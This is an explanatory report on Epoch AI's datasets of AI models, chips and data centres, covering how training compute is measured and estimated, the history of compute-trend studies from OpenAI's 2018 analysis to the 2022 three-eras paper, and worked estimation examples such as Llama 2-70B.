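# Epoch AI's datasets on AI models, training compute and hardware trends

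## What do Epoch AI's datasets contain, and what do the numbers measure?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects and publishes data on AI models, the computation used to train them, and the chips and data centres that supplied it. Volunteers began the work in 2021. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they founded the organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute.

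Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Each pass takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Models trained with more arithmetic have generally performed better, so the total is a rough gauge of how far a developer has scaled up. Few developers publish the full total, so many of Epoch AI's figures are estimates.

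### Units and growth rates

Epoch AI measures training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step on numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how staff fill in missing values, sets a few conventions for counting them. A multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, even though chips often perform it as one step, because chip makers usually quote speeds that way. A 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, although the 32-bit operation is more precise. For old models that ran on integer arithmetic, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead.

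FLOP/s is a speed, and relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to its models database, uses Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, as its running example. Meta trained it on Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. One such chip at full speed for a day would perform about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Real training runs never reach the peak, because chips wait for memory and for each other. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of it, a fraction known as utilization. Llama 2-70B took about 1.72 million chip-hours, equivalent to a thousand chips running for 72 days. Allowing for utilization, that is roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

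Training compute normally covers only the run that produced the finished model, not failed or exploratory runs. It is less clear whether it includes fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model, often for a narrower purpose). Epoch AI's guide to its fields defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but its estimation guide puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The difference is probably trivial for most older models, but it matters more when a developer uses a lot of compute after the main run.

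Epoch AI's charts use logarithmic axes, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by ten, because the values span many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For example, about four orders of magnitude in training compute separate GPT-2 from GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released some four years apart. On an ordinary chart with GPT-4 ten metres up the wall, GPT-2 would be one millimetre above the floor, and nearly every other model before GPT-4 would be crowded near it. On a logarithmic axis, growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line, and the line's steepness shows the growth rate. The drawback is that errors also look smaller, so an estimate that is three times too high is only about half a step out of place.

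The same growth rate can appear in three forms. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, it doubles log2(*g*) times a year, so:

doubling time in months = 12 / log2(*g*)

Growth of 4.4 times a year means a doubling time of about 5.6 months, because log2(4.4) is about 2.14 and 12 / 2.14 is about 5.6. The base-10 logarithm of the growth factor gives orders of magnitude per year, here 0.64. A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to annual growth of 2^(12/*d*), so a ten-month doubling time is growth of about 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the growth in training compute of frontier language models in all three forms: 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Small differences in annual growth compound, so six years at 4.4 times a year multiplies compute by about 7,300, and six years at 5 times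 a year by about 15,600.

Epoch AI measures whole fleets of chips in another unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that staff divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit also measures speed, using figures from the specification sheet. How fast a chip runs a trained model also depends on its memory and its links to other chips, and in November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that includes both. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year by that index, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity alone.

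### The datasets

Four of the datasets cover AI chips from manufacture to use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of the scarcest manufacturing inputs chip designers use, and the sales dataset estimates how many finished chips they deliver. *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among the companies that hold them, and *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers have available. Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the owners dataset assigns those chips to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, while the users dataset assigns them to OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding the two datasets together would count chips twice.

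Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* dataset lists groups of linked chips that staff found in news reports, papers and existing lists. Epoch AI has marked it as deprecated and points users to its newer data centre database, which is based on satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI does not maintain a database of the text available for training, but it published a study of that stock in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* measures text in tokens, the fragments that language models process, each about 0.8 of an English word.

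| Dataset | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Machine learning models since 1950, with compute, parameters, data, hardware and cost | 3,731 models |
| Machine learning hardware | Types of AI chip, with speed and release price where known | Over 180 types |
| GPU clusters (deprecated) | Groups of linked chips, for AI or other work | Over 500; 10–20% of world cluster performance in March 2025 |
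| AI data centres | Sites with AI chips, with power, computing capacity and construction dates | 96 sites, 15.1 gigawatts |
| AI chip sales | Chips delivered by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, by quarter from 2022 | About 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 |
| AI chip owners | The same five designers' chips, by owner | Quarterly, 2022 to 2025 |
| AI chip users | Computing power available to leading US developers | Five developers |
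| AI chip components | Logic wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory used by four designers | Eight quarters, 2024 to 2025 |
| Training data stock | Public human-written text good enough to train on | About 300 trillion tokens (90% interval: 100 to 1,000 trillion) |

The chip sales total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026), which puts the number running at that date nearer 16 million, since chips take time to install. The data centre total of 15.1 gigawatts covers computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's figure including cooling and other overheads is 19.6 gigawatts. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that the 86 sites then in its database accounted for 44% of global AI compute.

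Epoch AI keeps adding datasets. In November 2026 it was also publishing a database of AI chip imports, based on customs and production data, and it has others on company finances, AI use at work and software vulnerabilities.

### What a model's record holds

Each row of the models database describes one model. Some fields are bibliographic, such as authors, date, and citations (16,911 for Llama 2). Others describe the training, which for Llama 2-70B means 70 billion parameters, one pass through the data, 1,000 chips, 1,728 hours, a utilization of 0.42, and a computing cost of about $1.1 million in 2023 dollars. The rest help a user judge how reliable the entry is. They include a confidence rating, which applies to the least certain of the compute, parameter and dataset figures, and free-text notes with the reasoning. The notes for Llama 2-70B calculate training compute in two ways, from chip-hours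 (7.7 × 10^23 FLOP) and from the size of the model and its data (8.4 × 10^23 FLOP). The results agree to within 10%, which is about as close as such estimates get.

Some values that look like measurements are calculated. For example, Epoch AI lists the power draw of Llama 2-70B's hardware as 795,557 watts, which it gets by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, by 1.82 for the servers around them, and by a factor for the building's cooling and other overheads. Some release dates are also approximate. When staff know only the month, they enter the 15th, and when they know only the year, they enter 1 July.

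### All, notable, frontier, large-scale

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three requirements for a model to enter the database. Reliable documents must show that the model exists, it must learn, and somebody must have trained it. The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, although no paper is devoted to it. It excludes a theoretical work on neural-analog reinforcement systems because that work contains no experimentally trained model.

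From this full list Epoch AI draws three smaller sets. A notable model must meet at least one of the following tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, normally shown on a recognised benchmark
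- historical significance, even without record performance
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that the model matters as much as those that pass the other tests

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a peer-reviewed publication in a reputable venue. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is higher, so it rises once that model costs more than $100 million. Epoch AI has changed its criteria over the years, and the public explorer page still gives an older citation threshold of 1,000.

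Frontier models are those with the most training compute at the time of their release. Epoch AI's field guide counts the top five, and 138 models have the label there, but *Data on AI Models* (2025), its overview of the same database, counts the top ten. The choice of cut-off can change the estimated growth rate, so anyone quoting a frontier growth rate has to check which one was used. Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that does not change over time. The database flags 521 models that exceeded it or may have exceeded it.

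The sets overlap. Llama 2-70B is in the full list, meets four separate criteria for notability and is well above the large-scale threshold, but it is not labeled a frontier model because other models had used far more compute by the time Meta released it.

### How much of the database is filled in

In late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, of which 1,128 (30%) were notable. Epoch AI had a training compute figure for 1,429 models (38%) and a parameter count for 64%. Only 15% of records had a training time and 6% a training cost. Just 63 models had a figure for utilization, the share of peak chip speed that went into useful training. For nearly every other model, estimating training compute from the number of chips and hours requires assuming a utilization.

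A chart of training compute shows a minority of the known models, and there is no reason to think they are a random sample. Obscure models are missing because nobody documented them well. Some prominent models are missing, or have very wide error bars, because their developers keep the details secret. When a model family comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute, which biases the chart towards large training runs.

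Coverage is also uneven across time and subject. In June 2026, the database had 3,545 models in total, including 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 131 from between 2010 and 2018. It had 215 models of every kind from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention. Audio generation and other specialised fields are probably covered less thoroughly than language and vision. A rising number of entries per year is therefore weak evidence about how many models the world produced.

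Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated web search and staff who follow the news. It aims to add major releases within two weeks, but minor ones can take months.

### Reuse, updates and funding

Anyone may use, copy and redistribute the data under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, with credit to the source and authors. Epoch AI publishes the models database as a spreadsheet file that it updates daily, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) promises the same for the chip sales data. The underlying research may be older. Epoch AI last updated the GPU clusters list in March 2026, and its estimate of the text stock is as old as the study that produced it. To protect its sources, Epoch AI removes the names and links of Chinese clusters from the public version of the clusters list and rounds their specifications to one significant figure.

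Donors pay for most of this work. Epoch AI's *Our funding* itemises roughly $50 million in donations since June 2022. About $48 million of that came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, including $2.74 million for the data centre tracker. Epoch AI also does paid work for companies whose models and chips it tracks, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It does not lobby or recommend policies, and it promises to disclose any industry sponsorship of its research. It holds part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks.

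## How did the training compute dataset begin?

The volunteers who started Epoch AI's models database took the idea of charting training compute, and most of their methods, from OpenAI. In May 2018, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems and found that the largest runs were doubling in size every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. In February 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues repeated the exercise with 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and got a doubling time of about 6 months, or about 4-fold growth a year.

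### OpenAI's 15 systems

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) starts with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that popularised deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). It ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems that DeepMind built in 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. They measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 FLOP.

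They used two estimation methods. Where they knew a network's structure, they counted operations:

FLOP = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × epochs

A forward pass runs one example through the network, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The factor of 2 counts the multiply and the add separately. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass plus the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much computation. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, at about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. Multiplying these figures by 2 and 3 gives roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which OpenAI reports as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

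Where the structure was unclear, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s each, so at 33% utilization it used about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The two results for AlexNet differ by only 7%, which is one of the closer matches. OpenAI lists 0.098 and 0.12 for VGG, another image network, and 22 and 31 for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. OpenAI had to guess for Google's translation system. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version Google had described, but trained for one epoch instead of ten. That implied 10 to 100 times more compute, so OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean, about 32. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within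 a factor of 2 or 3, and they checked most of their figures with the people who had built the systems.

Errors of that size have little effect on the trend. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 320,000 times AlexNet's. This is close to the 300,000-fold increase OpenAI reported, and amounts to about 18 doublings in five years. If the figure for either system were wrong by a factor of three, the implied doubling time would change by about 10%.

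OpenAI later corrected the post. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording from 17 May, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. The original also gave Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, an 18-month doubling time, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase. The corrected text gives 3.4 months, two years for Moore's law and a 7-fold increase. The original chart caption already gave the fitted line as 3.43 months, so 3.5 was probably loose rounding. The 3.5-month figure still spread, and Carey was using it in July.

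Amodei and Hernandez fitted the trend only to the largest runs, because they thought those were the best guide to how powerful the best models were. An appendix to the post lists important results that used little compute, including *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero that year.

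In November 2019 Girish Sastry and three OpenAI colleagues added about ten older systems to the chart, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. They aimed only for the right order of magnitude for these systems, whose papers often omit details of the computers used. From 1959 to 2012 training compute doubled about every two years, close to the pace of Moore's law, and the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, had little visible effect on the trend.

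### The trend stalls

Carey argued in 2018 that the trend would soon become unaffordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and expected the largest experiments to become ten times as expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a single experiment would cost $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, within about four and a half years. A government willing to spend as large a share of GDP as the United States spent on the Manhattan Project could keep up for five or six years. He noted that the trend could stop sooner than these upper limits. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic and told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years.

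Growth in training compute soon slowed. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend line in 2021 would have required a run about 100 times larger than that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

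Lohn and Musser (2022) support the same conclusion with a different comparison in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They estimate that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. OpenAI had found a 300,000-fold increase by 2017, so this implies only one more doubling in about three years. Lohn and Musser still used the 3.4-month doubling time to project future training costs, and concluded that growth at that rate could not last.

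### From parameter counts to compute

The dataset began with volunteers collecting parameter counts, which are easier to find than compute. Jaime Sevilla, then at the University of Aberdeen, asked for people who could spend an hour a week filling in a spreadsheet. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, he described the first goal as one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main field. He admitted that the criteria were not well defined. The team looked for papers with more than 1,000 citations, improvements of more than 10% over the previous best result, and historical importance, which they judged themselves. In mid-2021 Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón released parameter counts for systems from 1952 to 2020, the largest public set they knew of.

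Lennart Heim used an early version of the compute data in *Transformative AI and Compute*, also in 2021. Using 57 models, he found that training compute doubled every 3.6 months over the period OpenAI had studied, and every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. Only three systems in the data, AlphaStar, Meena and GPT-3, used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Heim warned that the selection of models was ambiguous and that most of the compute figures were estimates.

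### The 2022 paper and its three eras

By February 2022 the list had grown to 123 systems, which Sevilla and colleagues called milestone models. Each had to learn, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and meet a test of importance, such as 1,000 citations or historical influence. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to collect citations, so the team chose those by judgement. They also added data, with permission, from three other trackers: Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker.

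They divided the history into three eras, with these results:

| Era | Models | Sample | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning, 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5 times |
| Deep Learning, 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3 times |
| Large-Scale, September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3 times |

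The last two rows overlap in time. Sevilla and colleagues think that ordinary models kept following the earlier trend after 2015, while a few companies began training far larger ones, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. These large models began two to three orders of magnitude above the earlier trend, and their training compute then grew more slowly.

Part of the middle row looks like a mistake. The paper lists regular-scale compute as rising from 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, but doubling every 5.7 months for twelve years would take it to about 3 × 10^22. The lower figure, and perhaps the wide interval, would be consistent with a fit that stopped around 2016. A more detailed table in the same paper is safer to quote. It covers 77 regular-scale models from 2010 to 2022 and gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.1 to 6.2.

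Deep learning is usually dated to 2012, because of AlexNet, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because researchers were already training deep networks on graphics chips by then. Starting in 2012 instead changes the doubling time of training compute for all models only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

#### Fitting the line

To get a doubling time, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

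log10(compute) = *a* + *b* × year

The slope *b* is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, which determines the doubling time. The line runs through the middle of the points, so it tracks the typical milestone model, while OpenAI's line tracked models that were unusually large for their time.

They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples of models from their list, allowing repeats. In each sample, they multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and 2 to allow for errors, then fitted a line. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times. They chose a factor of 2 because their two estimation methods had differed by about that much on the few papers where they tried both.

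This covers chance in the choice of models and independent errors in the estimates, but not errors that many estimates share. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web summary of the paper, mentions that the team often assumed a utilization of 10%, where OpenAI had assumed 33%. With the lower assumption, the same number of chip-hours gives a compute estimate 3.3 times lower. If the assumption is equally wrong in every year, the trend line moves up or down but the growth rate stays the same. If real utilization improved over time, the growth rate is off too.

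The growth rate is easier to reproduce than the total growth. The web summary of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* says training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Heim (2023), a summary with the same title, gives a factor of 55 million over 12 years, which matches a doubling time of 5.6 months. The 10 billion figure probably comes from comparing the largest models of 2022 with ordinary ones from 2010.

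### Why 3.4 months became about 6

The 2022 data agree with OpenAI about OpenAI's own period. Between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaZero in December 2017, Sevilla and colleagues have 31 models, twice as many as OpenAI had, and a doubling time of 3.7 months with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2. So neither a larger sample nor different estimates explain much of the gap. The longer doubling time comes from adding the years after 2017. The paper breaks the period up as follows, with doubling times in months and sample sizes in brackets:

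| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (24) | 3.0 (7), from September 2015 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (62) | 4.2 (47) | 8.7 (15) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (93) | 5.7 (72) | 10.7 (19), from September 2015 |

Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. The first is that a single trend was very fast until the end of 2017 and slower afterwards. The second is that large-scale models split off from the rest in late 2015, and OpenAI fitted one line through both groups. A few very large models near the end of the period OpenAI studied would then have made the line steeper than either group's long-run growth.

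They prefer the split because a single trend failed to predict what happened after 2017, as Lyzhov had found, and because they think companies suddenly became willing to spend much more on a few prestige projects. They cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The AlphaGo Zero figure probably overstates what DeepMind paid, because Carey got the same $35 million by applying Google's public cloud prices and thought the company's internal cost was about a tenth of that.

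The table only partly supports the split. As the team points out, regular-scale growth was about equally fast before and after 2017, and growth among the large models slowed sharply. But the regular-scale series has a doubling time of under 5 months in each half and 5.7 months overall, which is possible only if the second trend line starts below the end of the first. It starts lower by a factor of about 5, compared with about 20 for all models together. Removing the large models therefore explains much of the break in the data. The rest may be due to noise, or to the team choosing its newest models differently.

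### Doubts about the third era

Sevilla and colleagues reported that they defined large-scale models by marking the points on the chart that seemed to stand apart, then searching for a rule that would pick out the same points. The rule uses a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model's compute, on a logarithmic scale, lies above or below the average for models published around the same time. Models from the later period with a Z-score above 0.76 counted as large-scale. The team dropped models more than 2 standard deviations below the average, often from unusual fields such as poker, from the analysis.

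A threshold of 0.76 is low. About 22% of values in any bell-shaped distribution lie above it, so the rule would label some models "large-scale" even if every model belonged to one trend. It selected 20 of the 83 models in the 2022 data, or 24%. The rule therefore cannot show that the large models were a separate group, and the case for a third era depends on the jump in compute around 2015 and the evidence about spending.

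The paper tests lower thresholds of 0.6 and 0.54, which raise the number of large-scale models from 20 to 26 and 32. The doubling time of their training compute rises only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6. The growth rate therefore does not depend much on the cut-off, but this is little evidence that large-scale models are a distinct category. Sevilla and colleagues name 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of the line, including Megatron-LM, DALL-E and OpenAI Five, which is a lot for a group of about 20.

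The paper also gives inconsistent numbers. The number of large-scale models is 16, 19 or 20, depending on the table. The text lists five low-compute models as excluded, while a figure shows seven. The window for comparing models is 1.5 years in one place and 2 in another. These differences don't change the results much, but anyone trying to reproduce them would have to guess which version the authors used.

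Sevilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that had set a new record for compute after 2016. It explained 66% of the variation, and 93% when they excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They therefore advise against relying on trends in record-setters, and say that the slower growth of large-scale models may also be noise. If the slowdown was real, they suggest it may have been caused by the global chip shortage, the difficulty of running very large clusters, limits on budgets, or large models that companies never disclosed.

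The paper also lists biases in the sample as a whole, which favours academic papers, work in English, and models that are large or recent. Adding more obscure papers evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing its slope, but recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so a larger dataset would probably change the growth rates somewhat. In the conclusion, the researchers say they are "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models", and the web summary calls the three eras one of the paper's "more speculative" contributions.

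### From spreadsheet to database

Epoch AI describes its models database as a continuation of the dataset for a 2022 paper. The original Google spreadsheet, Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), is still online, marked as deprecated and with a link to the current version. The paper credits nine people with the dataset, and the spreadsheet's final list of contributors has 20. The spreadsheet already had separate tabs for all systems and for notable ones, and a form through which anyone could suggest a paper. The team had 98 compute estimates for notable models released from 2010 to 2022, and by May 2024 it had 333 for models released since 2010.

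The three-era framing has held up less well than the data. The web summary now opens with a pointer to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 update that replaces the 0.76 rule with the top-ten definition of a frontier model, which is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. On the 2024 data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010 and the new one gives 5.3. Epoch AI also found that frontier growth slowed around 2018, whether or not it included the two AlphaGo systems. It is not confident about the cause or the exact date, but this finding is closer to a single slowing trend, the interpretation that Sevilla and colleagues considered less likely in 2022.

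## How is training compute estimated when developers publish details?

If a developer has published its own figure for training compute, Epoch AI uses that. Otherwise, it still relies on the two methods OpenAI used in 2018, counting operations and calculating from the hardware used. The choice depends on what the developer disclosed, and for a well-documented model staff can use both methods and check one against the other.

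### Counting operations

The general formula is:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × training examples × epochs

The factor of 3 covers the forward pass plus the backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the backward pass does two calculations for each layer. It calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which the training software uses to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

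The ratio is one rather than two for the first layer, because no layer comes before it. Updating the parameters after every example would raise the ratio for the other layers to three, but developers normally update them once per large batch, which adds negligible computation.

To get the cost of the forward pass, staff add up the layers. A layer that connects *N* inputs to *M* outputs costs about 2 × *N* × *M* FLOP, because each connection needs one multiplication and one addition. In a language model each parameter is roughly one connection, which the model uses once per token. A forward pass therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the formula becomes:

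training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The token count includes repeats, so data used in two passes counts twice. The shortcut fails for networks that reuse their parameters, such as image networks that slide one small filter across a whole picture.

For convolutional networks, the formula in Epoch AI's current estimation guide mistakenly multiplies by the squares of the image's height and width. The table in the 2022 guide instead multiplies by the height, the width and the square of the filter size. The 2022 guide's worked example contains the same mistake, which inflates the compute for one layer 6,400-fold. The error is probably only in the documentation, since database entries that far off would stand out.

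#### Example: the 2017 Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* gives enough detail to count the operations in its largest model layer by layer. The model represents each token as 1,024 numbers. It has six pairs of encoder and decoder layers, and each pair contains three attention sublayers, which combine information from different tokens, and two fully connected sublayers. Each attention sublayer has 16 "heads" that work with 64 numbers each. Epoch AI assumes an average sequence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000.

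| Part | Calculation | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| One attention sublayer | 2 × 16 × (64 × (2 × 64 + 64) + 20 × (64 + 64) + 64 × 1,024) | 2.6 × 10^6 |
| One fully connected sublayer | 2 × 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 | 1.7 × 10^7 |
| All six pairs | 6 × (3 × 2.6 × 10^6 + 2 × 1.7 × 10^7) | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| Final layer | 2 × 1,024 × 30,000 | 6.1 × 10^7 |
| Whole forward pass | 2.5 × 10^8 + 6.1 × 10^7 | 3.1 × 10^8 |

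The developers trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. So:

3.1 × 10^8 × 3 × 7.5 × 10^9 = 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP

This estimate is probably somewhat low. The calculation uses an input of 64 numbers for each attention head, but in the Transformer every head receives all 1,024 and reduces them to 64. Correcting that raises the total to about 9.3 × 10^18. The shortcut formula, with the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, and OpenAI's 2018 figure for the same paper works out to 7.7 × 10^18. The highest of the four estimates is less than 1.4 times the lowest, so the error hardly matters on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude.

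### Working from the hardware

The second formula is:

training compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

#### Example: ImageGPT

ImageGPT was a 2020 OpenAI model that generated pictures. OpenAI disclosed that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. Epoch AI takes the V100's peak speed as 125 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 30% utilization. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

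2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the first number. The 125 trillion is the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, and OpenAI didn't say which number format it used. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit because a large company training a large model in 2020 had good reason to use the fastest option. For models from before 2019, the usual assumption is the slower 32-bit format. Settings are harder to guess for academic work. Of a few PhD students interviewed for the 2022 guide, most did not try to optimise their training runs, so the guide recommends looking up the default settings of the software used. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Epoch AI thinks these unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of four.

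Some papers do not name the chip. In that case, the 2022 guide suggests using the average peak speed of the chips in other papers from the same year. For 32-bit arithmetic, that average is 1.6 trillion FLOP/s in 2012 and 58 trillion in 2020.

#### Example: Llama 2-70B by both methods

Llama 2-70B is one of the few models with enough published detail for both methods. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on A100 chips. With the A100's 16-bit peak of 311.84 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 40%, Epoch AI calculates:

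1,720,320 × 3,600 × 311.84 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta also reported 70 billion parameters and one pass through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The second result is about 9% higher. The agreement is partly luck, because a utilization of 30% would have given 5.8 × 10^23 and 50% would have given 9.7 × 10^23. The two methods would match at 43.5%.

Epoch AI's database entry is 8.1 × 10^23, between the two. The utilization of 0.42 in the same record is the ratio of that figure to what the chips would have done at full speed, so it isn't an independent check on the estimate.

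### Why Epoch AI prefers to count

Counting operations avoids having to guess utilization, which varies widely and which developers rarely publish. The 2022 guide lists about 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard, 43 to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximize it, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. It recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Utilization in a real run could easily differ from the assumed rate by a factor of 1.5 or more.

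Epoch AI records utilization in two fields. One gives the share of peak speed used for operations that contributed to the model, and the other includes everything the chips did, even work that had no effect on the result. Epoch AI prefers the first because it makes the hardware method agree with the operation-counting method.

The 2022 guide compared the two methods on a few models, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Counting operations doesn't work when a developer keeps the size of the model or its training data secret, and chip-hours may then be the best evidence available. The team also tried profilers, software that measures operations directly, but they gave unreliable results for the backward pass.

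### Conventions that change the result

Some researchers and profilers count a multiply-add as one operation instead of two. Figures copied from papers that do this need to be doubled to match the two-operation convention, or the estimate will be half what it should be.

Epoch AI does not adjust for number formats, so lower precision can raise a model's training compute without any more useful work. Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit. The same chip-hours at the same utilization therefore give about twice as much compute if the developer used 8-bit numbers.

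#### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Epoch AI counts only the active experts. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. It was pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Pretraining therefore took at least 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 33 times too high.

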